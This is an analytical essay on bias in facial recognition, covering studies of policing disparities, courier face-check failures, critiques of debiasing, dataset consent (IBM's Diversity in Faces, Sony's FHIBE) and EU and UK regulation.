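If facial recognition increases unequal policing, cities that use it might have larger racial gaps in arrests. Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, tested this with data on 1,136 American cities in 2016. They found that police use of the technology was associated with a larger gap. Black arrest rates were higher than otherwise expected and white arrest rates were lower. These differences were clearest among adults.

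A simple comparison would be misleading, because cities that buy facial recognition differ from cities that do not. Johnson and colleagues used a "doubly robust" method, which in its usual form works like this:

1. Estimate each city's chance of using the technology from characteristics such as its size and crime rate.
2. Give more weight to cities that did something unlikely. A city that had a 25 per cent chance of using the technology, and did use it, counts as 1 / 0.25 = 4 cities.
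3. Separately, predict each city's arrests from the same characteristics, and use the predictions to correct the weighted comparison.

In large samples, the method gives the right answer if either the estimated chances or the predicted arrests come from a correct model. But neither can account for a difference that nobody measured. If police chiefs who favour aggressive patrols also like to buy new technology, their cities will have both more facial recognition and more arrests of Black people, even if the software causes none of those arrests. Data from a single year also cannot show whether the disparity grew after the police adopted facial recognition.

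The lower white arrest rate deserves particular caution, because false positives that fall mainly on Black people could explain more Black arrests but would not obviously reduce white ones. Perhaps officers had less time for other suspects, or the cities differed in some way the model did not account for. Police also make most arrests without using facial recognition, so it would be surprising if the software alone had a large effect on a city's arrest rates.

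In Scientific American, two of the researchers argued that even "mistake-free software" would probably contribute to unequal enforcement, because police are concentrated in Black neighbourhoods and officers follow a computer's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. But they also blamed unbalanced training data, and the city comparison cannot separate the effect of errors from the effect of how police use correct results.

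The later study *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) found, by contrast, that facial recognition reduced homicide and other serious violence without adding to racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. It used data on 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 to compare changes in cities that adopted the technology with changes in cities that had not yet done so. For example, if violence fell by 12 per cent in the first group and 8 per cent in the second over the same period, the estimated effect of the technology would be a reduction of four percentage points.

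This design is better suited to showing cause, because a city's fixed characteristics cannot explain a change within it. It still assumes that the two groups of cities would otherwise have followed similar trends, which might not be true if some cities adopted facial recognition alongside other reforms. The two findings are also compatible. Officers have less discretion over whether to pursue a murder than over whether to arrest someone for a minor offence, so the technology could widen the racial gap in minor arrests without changing the gap in arrests for violent crime. In a later article quoted by beSpacific, Thaddeus and Natasha Johnson, who worked on the 2022 study, argued that the real problem is "how it's used" and that responsible use saves lives.

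### Whether the tool is to blame

Defenders of facial recognition can reply that some groups commit more of the crimes police are investigating, so equal scanning rates would make no sense. This could explain part of the South Wales disparity, which falls from 4.2 to 2.6 when calculated relative to arrests. But arrests are an imperfect measure of offending, and police decisions affect both numbers.

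Data on how often scans proved useful for each group would help show whether officers discriminate in choosing whom to scan. In South Wales, 48 per cent of matches led to an arrest and a third led to no further action, but those figures combine all groups. If, for example, half of the matches for white people led to an arrest but only a quarter of those for minority people did, that would suggest officers had needed less reason to scan the minority people. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because an officer who scans a group too readily may also arrest its members too readily.

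The defender may also say that the fault lies with where police patrol and whom they stop, and that the software only carries out officers' instructions. This is probably true of many of the cases here, but it counts against the first premise of the sufficiency argument. If patrols and stops cause the unequal treatment, then unequal error rates do not, and correcting the software will not end the unequal treatment.

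The reply does show that facial recognition does not cause every injustice around a scan. If an officer would have stopped the same man anyway, the app adds only the scan. The technology makes matters worse when it leads to stops that would not otherwise have happened, or adds consequences to those that would have. Rite Aid's cameras seem to have added consequences by letting an accusation in one store follow a customer into many others.

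### What correct matches can do for people

Accurate matching also helps people, including members of the groups that police scan most. It can clear a suspect by showing that the person on the video is someone else. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* says that finding a suspect might take two weeks or more by traditional methods but hours, sometimes minutes, with the software. *Police Tech* (2023), by ITIF, an American think tank that favours new technology, says police can also use it to search for missing children. If the software has reduced homicide in American cities, Black residents have probably benefited most, because they are far more likely than white residents to be murdered.

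These benefits could justify a neutral practice that affects one group more, provided police could not achieve them with a less burdensome one, but they would not justify using race to choose whom to scan. A force could use the software to find missing children without letting officers scan anyone they liked, and South Wales Police could keep scanning for missing people even if they stopped their other scans.

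The fairest comparison is often with what police would do without the software. Eyewitness errors have contributed to many convictions that DNA tests later overturned. A reliable match would be an improvement if it replaced a doubtful witness, but less of one if it replaced an investigation. In February 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. He said officers "shouldn't be arresting people based on the AI tools alone".

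Scanning could make ordinary stops shorter, but it could also make them more frequent. When an officer cannot confirm someone's name, a quick scan might spare that person a trip to the police station, but it also leaves the officer more time to stop others. Suppose police make 1,000 stops of 20 minutes each, and an app cuts each stop to five minutes. If they then make 5,000 stops, the total time people spend detained rises from 20,000 minutes to 25,000. If officers choose people in the same proportions as before, the minority share of that time does not change. The 271 scans in South Wales are too few to show whether scanning will make British stops shorter or more frequent, but American immigration agents allegedly made more than 100,000 scans in about seven months.

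## What debiasing gives and costs the groups it is meant to help

Debiasing helps most where people want a system to recognise them. A courier who has to pass a face check before starting work loses money when the check fails. The objections come mainly from people who expect others to use the corrected system against them, or who think the work of correcting it is itself harmful. If they are right, the third premise of the sufficiency argument is false, because removing the errors would leave or create serious discriminatory harm.

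### People the software fails to recognise

Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. At first the app did not regularly ask him for selfies, but the checks, which used Microsoft's software, became more frequent, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform because of "continued mismatches" between photographs of his face. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, helped fund his legal claim. EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* reports that the company did not tell him about the process that led to his suspension or give him an effective way to challenge it. Uber Eats later restored his account but never fully explained how it had reached that decision.

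Uber told the BBC that its checks include "robust human review". The law firm BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024) reports that in the tribunal Uber blamed part of what happened on a human error that it said was unrelated to Manjang's race. The two sides settled in March 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software was biased.

Even a low error rate can cost people their work if an app checks them often. If each check wrongly rejects a worker with probability e, and one check does not affect the next, then

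chance of at least one rejection in n checks = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each check is independent, a worker whom the system wrongly rejects 0.1 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of at least one rejection over 200 checks. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent. Real failures probably cluster, because the same person uses the same phone in the same light, so a few workers will have many rejections and most will have none.

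If the software failed, better accuracy would probably have kept Manjang at work. But it would not have given him, or the next courier the app wrongly rejected, an explanation or an appeal. A prompt review by someone who could restore the account would have helped no matter what caused the mismatch.

In 2021, the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain claimed that Uber's algorithm was five times more likely to get darker-skinned workers dismissed and that hundreds of drivers and couriers had lost their livelihoods, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Union battles Uber over face-technology system* (2021) reported. These figures come from one side of a legal dispute. They also look high beside NIST's results, in which missed matches varied little between groups. Photo quality may explain some of the difference, since NIST used good photographs and a courier may have to take a selfie in a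 dark doorway.

Hassein mentions an automated checker for passport photographs that registered Asian people's open eyes as closed. A developer could fix this with more varied training photographs. The fix seems unlikely to harm anyone, because the checker does not need to identify people and applicants want it to accept their pictures.

An audit by race and gender can still miss errors that affect people with facial differences, such as a large birthmark or scars from a burn. Suppose a system fails one in five of these people, and they make up one in 500 of every racial group. Those failures would add only 0.04 percentage points to each group's error rate, so the groups would look equal even though the system regularly locked these people out.

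### Whether it helps to be recognised by the police

Hassein supports the fight against biased software "abstractly", but he asks who would gain from systems "capable of reliably identifying Black people". He writes as someone who wants to abolish police and prisons. His argument is roughly this:

1. The people who control facial recognition on any large scale will mostly be the police and others who oppress Black people.
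2. They will use it for that purpose. His examples include Baltimore's police, who used it to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death.
3. Software that recognises Black people more reliably makes this easier.
4. So Black people have no reason to help improve it, and may gain "some temporary advantages" by staying partly hidden.

Whether bias hides Black people from facial recognition depends on which errors the software makes. Hassein's 2017 argument started from software that failed to detect Black faces at all, and so could not match them to names. But the large differences in NIST's later tests were in false positives, which don't hide anyone, and the live system in Essex recognised Black participants more often than others. Present-day bias therefore seems to do little to hide Black people, and even someone who shares Hassein's view of the police has reason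 to want fewer false positives.

His third step could still be right, since police who trust the software may use it more. Researchers could test this by counting searches and stops by race before and after some forces install a more accurate system, and comparing the changes with those in forces that keep the old one. British forces' incomplete search records would make that difficult.

Alice Xiang, a researcher at Sony AI, gives a reason to doubt that staying out of the training data protects people. In *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, she separates the harms of being seen, such as surveillance, from the harms of being "mis-seen", such as a false match. She points out that developers trained many systems on few minority faces, yet police still used them against minorities. In 2019 police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, after a faulty match. He spent ten days in jail and paid nearly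 $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed for lack of evidence.

Hassein would ban police use of the technology, which would also have protected Parks. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a ban is politically achievable. Improving police software may weaken the case for a ban where one is likely, but if police will go on using the software for years, refusing to reduce its false positives leaves people like Parks exposed to them.

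### Whether fixing bias diverts attention

In *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, who study information law and ethics, accept that bias is real but call it "a captivating diversion". They argue that bias has social causes, which engineers hide when they treat it as a problem of computation. They also argue, much as Hassein does, that designers who add more women of colour to the data only help to perfect "vast instruments of surveillance and classification".

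The third complaint, which critics consider the most urgent, is that work on bias draws attention away from larger questions. *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, a summary by the translation company cApStAn, quotes some of these questions, beginning with "Should we be building these systems at all?"

The best support for this claim about people's attention would be a case in which legislators dropped a proposed ban, or funders stopped paying for research on one, because a vendor had reduced its error rates. The existing evidence is less direct. Balayn and Gürses found that European policy put debiasing first, and the British government responded to poor test results by buying another algorithm. Neither example shows that officials would otherwise have considered giving up the technology.

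There is also some evidence against the claim that research on bias uses up the public's interest. Gebru (2019) records in *Race and Gender* that after *Gender Shades* appeared, Kamala Harris, Cory Booker and Cedric Richmond, all then in Congress, called for regulation of police use. San Francisco passed its ban the following year. The order of events does not prove that the research led to either response. Its effect may depend on who reads it. An engineer may stop at the error rate because that is the part an engineer can change, while a campaigner can use the same number to argue against buying the system.

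### What a clean audit permits

Another objection is that equal error rates help an operator get permission for wider use, including uses the audit never examined. Buolamwini herself warned in January 2019 that accuracy and technical fairness without "algorithmic justice" can produce tools "that are weaponized" (quoted in MIT Technology Review, *Making face recognition less biased doesn’t make it less scary*, 2019).

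British officials do cite clean results this way, as a minister did when he told Parliament about the new algorithm. But British police had already been searching their database by face for years without such a result. So police can use facial recognition widely without a clean audit, though one may still make expansion easier.

An experiment could measure how much equal error rates increase public support for police use of facial recognition. Researchers would describe the same police system to randomly chosen adults, tell half of them that its error rates were equal across groups and the other half that they were not, and ask which uses they would allow. It would be reasonable for the first half to give more support to finding burglars, since they were told about a better system, but more support for identifying protesters would suggest that they were reading too much into the error rates,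 which are no evidence about whether the police should be watching a protest.

A clean result may also depend on the measure the auditor chose. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners which shows that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias. It is easy to see how metrics could disagree. Suppose two systems produce these results:

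| | False positives per million, group 1 | False positives per million, group 2 | True matches missed, group 1 | True matches missed, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 4 | 2% | 2% |
| System B | 3 | 3 | 1% | 3% |

Suppose system A produces more false positives for one group, and system B produces more missed matches for one group. An auditor who measures only one kind of error will certify the system biased in the other. A's bias is probably worse in police searches because it exposes the group to more wrongful suspicion. In a courier's app, B's bias would probably be worse because it locks the group out of work more often.

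### The labels an audit needs

Xiang writes that checking whether a dataset is diverse requires a set of categories, some notion of the right proportions, and a label for each face. An auditor therefore has to do some of the sorting that critics of facial classification object to. Balayn and Gürses want independent bias audits, but EDRi, in its summary of their report, also calls for "hard limits" on auditors' access to sensitive data and asks policymakers not to increase surveillance of minorities in the name of debiasing.

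There are four common sources for the labels:

| Source | What it records | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How people describe themselves | They choose their own label | Somebody has to contact each person, and nobody can check the answer |
| Annotators | How strangers see the person | It works on photographs that already exist | Annotators rely on stereotypes |
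| Country of origin | An entry in an official record | It is cheap and fairly consistent | People from one country can look very different |
| Skin tone | The colour of the skin, or of the skin in the picture | It avoids racial categories | Lighting changes it, and it leaves out other features |

Buolamwini and Gebru chose to audit by skin type partly because racial categories are unstable. Gebru also cites the sociologist Ellis Monk, who notes that some studies find inequalities by skin tone among African Americans as large as those between Black and white Americans. An audit by race alone could miss these inequalities among African Americans.

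A person can judge skin type by eye, as a dermatologist did for *Gender Shades*, or a program can calculate skin tone from the pixels. The usual formula gives an angle:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

The individual typology angle (ITA) is calculated from L, the lightness of the skin on a scale from 0 to 100, and b, how yellow it is. A larger angle means lighter skin. Suppose a man's cheek has an L of 70 and a b of 15 in daylight. His angle is 53 degrees, which counts as light. If a dim room lowers L to 55 without changing b, the angle falls to 18 degrees, which counts as tan, even though his skin is the same.

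*Meta Balanced Network for Fair Face Recognition* (2022) describes datasets that used this angle to sort celebrities' photographs into eight tones, with a manual check of the test images. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a labelled collection of web photographs, includes two pictures of Barack Obama in which his skin tone differs because of the light, and its makers took this as a reason to label ethnicity instead of skin tone. If dim photographs end up in the darker categories, a system that fails in poor light will seem biased against dark skin, and a developer may correct the wrong fault.

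No single source of labels is best for every audit. Annotators' labels suit a study of how strangers treat people, as they did in the study of recruiters. Self-report is better for testing whether a product works for people who describe themselves in a certain way. An audit of face matching may need both skin tone and ancestry, because either can affect how a camera records a face or how a network distinguishes it from others.

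A label usually does less harm in an audit than in a deployed system. The auditor needs to count the system's errors in each group, and does not have to make a decision about any of the people. If an annotator records a woman as a man in a test set of 10,000 faces, the result becomes very slightly less accurate, whereas a camera that makes the same mistake at the door of a women's changing room keeps her out.

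The labels can do more harm if people outside the audit get them. For example, the thief who sorted stolen templates needed a set of labelled faces to do it. A published label can also reveal a person's pronouns, which is dangerous in some countries. Whether an audit's labels are acceptable therefore depends a good deal on who holds them, whether the people in the pictures agreed, and what prevents reuse.

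### IBM's Diversity in Faces

IBM's attempt to make facial recognition fairer went wrong on all of these points. In January 2019 the company released descriptions of about a million faces. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) argued in *Diversity in Faces* that age, gender and skin colour were not enough to capture how faces vary, so they used ten "coding schemes", including distances and ratios between parts of the face, symmetry, contrast and skin colour. They acknowledged that oversimplifying gender could make the technology unfair, but the collection still included a computer's prediction of each person's gender.

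The researchers had no labels for race, and Xiang describes the measurements of skin and skull as an indirect way to capture racial differences. She warns that others could misuse these measurements, as physiognomists misused similar ones.

The faces IBM used came from Flickr, a photo-sharing website. In *IBM Diversity in Faces*, Harvey (2021) found "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" among the ten most common tags in a sample. IBM used only pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a photograph without paying. But these licences cover the photographer's copyright, and the people in the pictures had not agreed to this use.

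A public relations executive with more than 700 photographs in IBM's collection told NBC News that none of the people he photographed knew about it. IBM offered to remove pictures if photographers emailed links to them, but it had not published a list of the pictures, so photographers could not easily find out whether theirs were included. NBC News' *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'* also reported that IBM had sold New York's police a system that could search camera footage for people with particular skin tones. IBM replied that its systems were "not inherently discriminatory" and that it would not take part in racial profiling.

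The collection posed an indirect danger, because better training data could improve a network that a customer then used with a database of named people. The collection itself contained no names, so a system trained on it could not have identified anyone in it by name. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute complained that Flickr users were unknowingly helping to train systems that others might use against those users' own communities.

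In 2020, people from Illinois sued IBM and four other companies under the state's biometric privacy law. The cases against IBM and the software firm FaceFirst ended by agreement, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. Microsoft and Amazon had downloaded the Diversity in Faces collection to see whether it would make their products work for a wider range of people, but neither went on to use it. A federal judge dismissed the claims against both in October 2022, as Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022) reports. Google settled in 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

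The lawsuits gave companies a reason to ask for consent, but also a reason not to look for bias. A company that never tests its software on different groups doesn't need a collection of faces, so it doesn't risk being sued over one.

### Sony's photographs with consent

Paying people for face scans is not enough to make collecting them fair. The AI Now Institute describes an effort to get face scans from Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta in exchange for five-dollar Starbucks gift cards. The institute connects this to "predatory inclusion", Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for programmes that include marginalised people but do them more harm than good.

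Sony AI tried to do better with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team bought 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories. Every person signed a consent form, and the median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage for the time involved. People reported their own pronouns rather than gender, and ancestry rather than race, and could choose more than one ancestry.

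People who were paid to appear in Sony's image collection can withdraw and keep the money. Sony then removes their pictures and tells everyone who has downloaded the collection to delete the old version, according to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Withdrawal does not affect software already developed with the pictures.

Xiang and colleagues' results suggest that detailed labels can make debiasing less intrusive. Three face matching models were less accurate for people who use "she/her", which the researchers traced to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces. This partly answers Hassein, as well as Powles and Nissenbaum, who all assume that a fairer system needs more data about the people it fails.

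The audits also found larger gaps for combinations of skin tone and ancestry than for either one alone, so skin tone is a poor substitute for ancestry. Even a clean result may depend on the test collection. Software for finding people in pictures did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE but better on lighter-skinned people in another collection, FACET. For one model, the difference seemed to come mostly from how much of the body was visible.

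Sony spent about $308,500 collecting 28,703 images with consent and kept just over a third of them, so each usable image cost about $30. At that price, a collection as large as IBM's would cost around $30 million before legal and technical costs, which a large company could afford but few universities could.

Good pay also attracted fraud. Sony's suppliers offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of strangers. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, then checked 400 of the remaining 2,017 people by hand and found 14 whose pictures were already online. It removed those 14 people too, but if the rate was the same among the people it did not check, several dozen of them may never have agreed to take part.

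The collection is small for the detail it offers. It divides people into 1,234 combinations of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. If a system failed on 10 per cent of pictures from one of these groups, an auditor with nine pictures would see no failures about 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹). The team therefore compared only groups with at least ten people when looking for the best and worst results.

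Sony's terms limit how much its photo collection can help the people most at risk. They forbid using it to train ordinary software or to evaluate tools for law enforcement or for sorting people into biometric categories. These rules protect the volunteers from helping to improve a police system they might object to. But an auditor checking whether a police system confuses Black women with one another has to find other photographs, such as mugshots or visa pictures, whose subjects had much less choice.

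According to Xiang's article, people want AI to recognise them but are uneasy about giving it their data. FHIBE reduces this conflict for phones and cameras, where the people who supply the pictures may also benefit from the product. It does much less for police searches, where Hassein's objection is strongest and false matches do the most damage.

### What audits gave campaigners

Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who worked with her, answer the charge that measuring bias only serves vendors with the results of their second audit. In January 2019, it retested the three companies from *Gender Shades* and added Amazon and Kairos. MIT Technology Review reports that the first three had all become more accurate for darker-skinned women, and that Microsoft's error rate for them had fallen below 2 per cent. The accuracy gap between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned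 women was 31 percentage points at Amazon and 23 at Kairos.

The first audit seems to have caused some of the improvement, since the companies it named did much better than the two it did not. Gebru adds that Microsoft and IBM released new versions within six months of the first results. Five companies are too few to rule out other explanations, but the timing makes it less likely that the vendors had planned to fix the problem anyway.

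The audits also gave campaigners numbers that legislators could understand. In June 2020, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to the police. Audits were only one of the pressures on them. The police murder of George Floyd had just set off protests across the United States, and Xiang attributes IBM's decision partly to the dispute over Diversity in Faces. Raji discussed the companies' decisions in Radical AI's *IBM, Microsoft, and Amazon Disavow Facial Recognition Technology*, where she said she had long believed it was good enough for a system to work, and began to panic when she joined an engineering team and saw how little worked.

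A campaign against facial recognition that relies on the software's errors can lose its argument when the software improves. Hassein himself suggested demanding that police give up "such unreliable surveillance technologies", and a vendor can answer that demand by making them reliable. Someone who wants a lasting restriction needs evidence about whom the police scan and what they do afterwards. Auditors could also collect that evidence, as the South Wales figures show, by auditing the police instead of the software.

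Measurement can also help individuals. To show that Uber's checks disadvantaged Black couriers, Manjang's lawyers would have wanted the rate of failed checks by race. Uber could have produced that rate only by asking couriers their race or having somebody guess it from their selfies, and asking would have been much easier to defend.

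## Removing labels, limiting uses and banning systems

A company can stop offering a label that is often wrong. Legislators can go further and forbid the label, restrict when police may search for a face, or ban a system outright. These remedies address some harms that debiasing cannot, but each leaves others in place.

### Withdrawing a label

In February 2020, Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service would label people in photographs "person" instead of "man" or "woman", because a person's gender cannot be inferred from their appearance. Microsoft had responded to *Gender Shades* by making its gender labels more accurate, but in June 2022 it announced that its Face service would stop inferring gender, along with emotion, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. It closed these features to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year to stop using them.

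Removing labels helps people most when there was no particular reason to label them. For example, a Cloud Vision customer who only wanted to sort holiday photographs could have ended up with a file of guesses about strangers' gender.

Microsoft and Google both continued to infer some things from faces. Microsoft kept the features in Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people, and let other customers apply to use all of them except emotion and gender. Google's service still estimated whether a face looked joyful, sad, angry or surprised. Amazon's Rekognition kept its two gender labels. Amazon warned customers in its documentation that the labels described appearance rather than identity. It also advised against using them for decisions about people's rights or access to services, but customers can ignore this guidance.

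General-purpose models have made withdrawing gender labels less effective. Google's Gemini labels gender correctly in most pictures, so a shop that cannot get the label from Cloud Vision can ask a chatbot instead. Developers can delete the gender field from a classifier's output, but it is harder to stop a general model from revealing gender, because any caption that uses "he" or "she" can do so. If users run an openly available model on their own computers, the developer cannot withdraw anything.

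A withdrawal also leaves competitors in the market. According to *Can the Biases in Facial Recognition Be Fixed; Also, Should They?* in Communications of the ACM, Clearview AI kept supplying American police forces when IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or paused their sales to the police in 2020. Its chief executive said that an independent study had found no racial bias in its system, though Clearview had commissioned the study.

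### The EU's forbidden inferences

A law can bind every company at once. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of biometric categorisation, which roughly means facial classification and its equivalents for voices and bodies. Most of its words affect who and what the ban covers:

| Words in the ban | What they mean |
|---|---|
| "placing on the market", "putting into service" or "use" | The ban binds customers as well as vendors |
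| "biometric categorisation systems" | Software for sorting people by their bodies or behaviour, unless the sorting is a technically necessary part of another service, such as trying on glasses on a screen |
| "categorise individually natural persons" | The system must label each person, so one that only estimated the make-up of a crowd might be legal |
| "based on their biometric data" | The inference must come from technical analysis of a face, voice or body, not from a name or an address |
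| "to deduce or infer" | A guess counts whether it is right or wrong, so accuracy is no defence |

The ban lists the traits that nobody may infer this way: race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. A company could not sell Wang and Kosinski's classifier in the EU as a way to find gay men, however accurate it became. An employer who asked a chatbot which applicants looked Muslim would probably break the law too, even if the chatbot's developer had not sold it for that purpose.

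The list does not include gender, age or disability, so this ban does not cover the Berlin ticket machines or a camera at the door of a women's gym. The omission was almost certainly not an oversight, because the Act's preamble mentions sex and age among the categories that such systems can assign. The list resembles an older one in EU data protection law, which gives extra protection to information about race, beliefs and sexuality but not sex. Legislators may therefore have followed the older law without deciding that gender recognition was harmless.

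One of the ban's two exceptions allows "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", so an auditor can still sort test photographs by race to compare error rates.

The second exception covers "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement" and is harder to interpret. On a narrow reading, police may sort images they already hold, for instance by hair or eye colour, the preamble's example. On a broad reading, they may infer the race of anyone whose face they capture. The broad reading would exempt the users who can do the most harm with a label. A separate EU law forbids police profiling that discriminates by race, belief or sexual orientation, but people would have to prove the discrimination after it happened.

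Data protection law protects "racial or ethnic origin", but the AI Act's ban mentions only race. If a system like the Uyghur alarm were used in Europe, a court might have to decide whether picking out Uyghurs counts as inferring race. It might also have to decide whether the ban's exception would allow the police to do it anyway.

Stark and Hutson would forbid much more. They want to abolish what they call physiognomic AI, and suggest that American legislators declare it unfair and deceptive under consumer law, extend biometric privacy laws to prohibit it, and keep it out of places open to the public, such as shops. Their definition includes inferring any legally protected trait, so it would cover gender. According to EDRi, Balayn and Gürses recommend banning AI services that "reproduce biological essentialisms". That wording describes the harm critics object to more closely than a list of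 traits does, but judges would find it difficult to apply. Adding gender to the EU's list would be simpler and would cover the gym camera, but it would not have helped Roxanne Tickle, because a person, rather than software, excluded her.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act permits other systems but classifies them as high-risk and attaches duties to them. These include systems that identify people at a distance, recognise emotions, or categorise people by "sensitive or protected attributes". Systems that check whether somebody is who they claim to be, such as those that unlock a phone, are exempt.

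It is unclear whether a gender classifier is high-risk. EU equality law prohibits sex discrimination, which suggests gender is a protected attribute. But the preamble explains the category by referring to the same data protection list that omits sex. If courts follow the preamble, a gender classifier could fall outside both the ban and the high-risk duties.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. They will also have to keep records and design their systems so that people can oversee them. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for systems of this kind.

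Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data, such as people's race, to find bias, but only under strict conditions. They may do so only if artificial or anonymous data would be inadequate, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once the bias has been corrected. This is a reasonable compromise between auditors' need for labels and the danger of collecting them. When the European Commission proposed the amendment, it also wanted to extend this permission to systems that are not high-risk.

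One duty requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, although a country can waive this for police and border agencies if it considers the check disproportionate. Two reviewers give less protection than they seem to, because they tend to be misled by the same blurred photographs. If each wrongly accepted 40 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 16 per cent. Because their mistakes overlap, the true figure would probably be higher.

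### The British plan

British police use facial recognition under a mixture of common law powers, general statutes and their own guidance. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office conceded that someone in Croydon, in south London, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and local police documents to understand the basis for live facial recognition cameras on their high street.

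On 4 November 2026, the government promised to replace this mixture with a single set of rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) describes a statute that would give police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations. It also describes a new oversight body that would take over and expand the work of the existing oversight bodies. In extreme cases, a court could issue an injunction to stop a police force that broke the rules from using the technology.

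Under the plan, the Home Office says, any technology police use must be "rigorously and independently tested" for bias or discrimination by age, gender or race. Such a rule might have exposed the problems with Cognitec's software years earlier. It would do less to prevent decisions like the police chiefs' move to abandon the fairer threshold, unless the law also required forces to use the settings that passed the test. The announcement does not mention disability, so software could pass even if it works poorly for people with facial scars. The replacement for Cognitec's algorithm will not be available to forces until 2027.

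A second rule concerns where police use the technology. Facial recognition would have to be "intelligence led and proportionate", and police could use it only when they believed that wanted people could be present in an area. In a busy place this would hardly restrict them. Suppose one person in 5,000 is on a watchlist and 20,000 people pass a camera in a day. If they come independently, then

chance that at least one wanted person passes = 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

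An officer could honestly hold that belief about almost any town centre. To prevent unequal selection, the rule would have to require officers to give a reason for choosing one area over another, and somebody would have to compare the areas they chose.

The announcement does not propose a ban on inferring gender, race or any other trait. The consultation had asked whether the law should cover "inferential" technology, which analyses bodies and movements to infer things such as emotions or actions. One example was software that alerts police when someone repeatedly paces a known suicide spot. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, answered that the law should cover any tool that classifies people or infers information about them, as well as tools that identify them. A law covering these tools would regulate them but could still permit their use.

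EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports another requirement, that systems be based on sound science. This could exclude software that claims to detect a criminal character, but it would not exclude software that really could predict sexual orientation, which is more dangerous.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics and public cameras. He supports the plan but says it lacks detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether each use was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money. His office's *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* had called for a very clear definition of "seriousness of harm" and serious penalties.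 Without such a definition, each police force could decide for itself that shoplifting justified scanning a crowd.

Campaigners wanted tighter limits. Liberty, a civil liberties group, asked for an EU-inspired model with independent authorisation and a short list of legitimate purposes written into the law. Privacy International (2026) argued that the government should first ask whether police should use these technologies at all, and should prohibit those that do too much harm.

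Police use of facial recognition is growing faster than the law governing it. The government is paying to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. If each van did as much scanning as before, new rules would have to cut unjustified stops per van by two thirds to keep the total from rising. Big Brother Watch objected that London's handheld trial lets police scan people without their consent. Harkness (2026) writes in *Britain’s facial recognition drive is turning sinister* that, on the day the government announced its safeguards, the Guardian and Liberty reported Home Office plans to use live facial recognition in immigration enforcement, after a trial at Holyhead ferry port.

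The oversight body could still check whom the police scan, which no test of an algorithm can show. Big Brother Watch had to use a freedom of information request to learn this about officers in South Wales. A regulator with powers of inspection could require every force to record whom it scans, then compare the figures and demand an explanation.

### Warrants, serious crimes and corroboration

Some places already restrict police use of facial recognition by law. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Maryland allows searches only for specified serious crimes and requires police to tell the defence when they have used the technology. Montana and Utah require a warrant. The EU's AI Act bans live identification by police in public places except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate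 suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

Limiting facial recognition to serious crimes could reduce inequality in whom police search for if officers have the most discretion over minor offences. Suppose a force runs 900 searches a year for minor offences, 360 of them for suspects from minorities, and 100 for serious crimes, 20 of them for suspects from minorities. The limit would reduce the minority share of searches from 38 to 20 per cent. It would also prevent some false matches because police would run fewer searches. It would not reduce the inequality if unequal treatment is as common in murder investigations as in drug cases.

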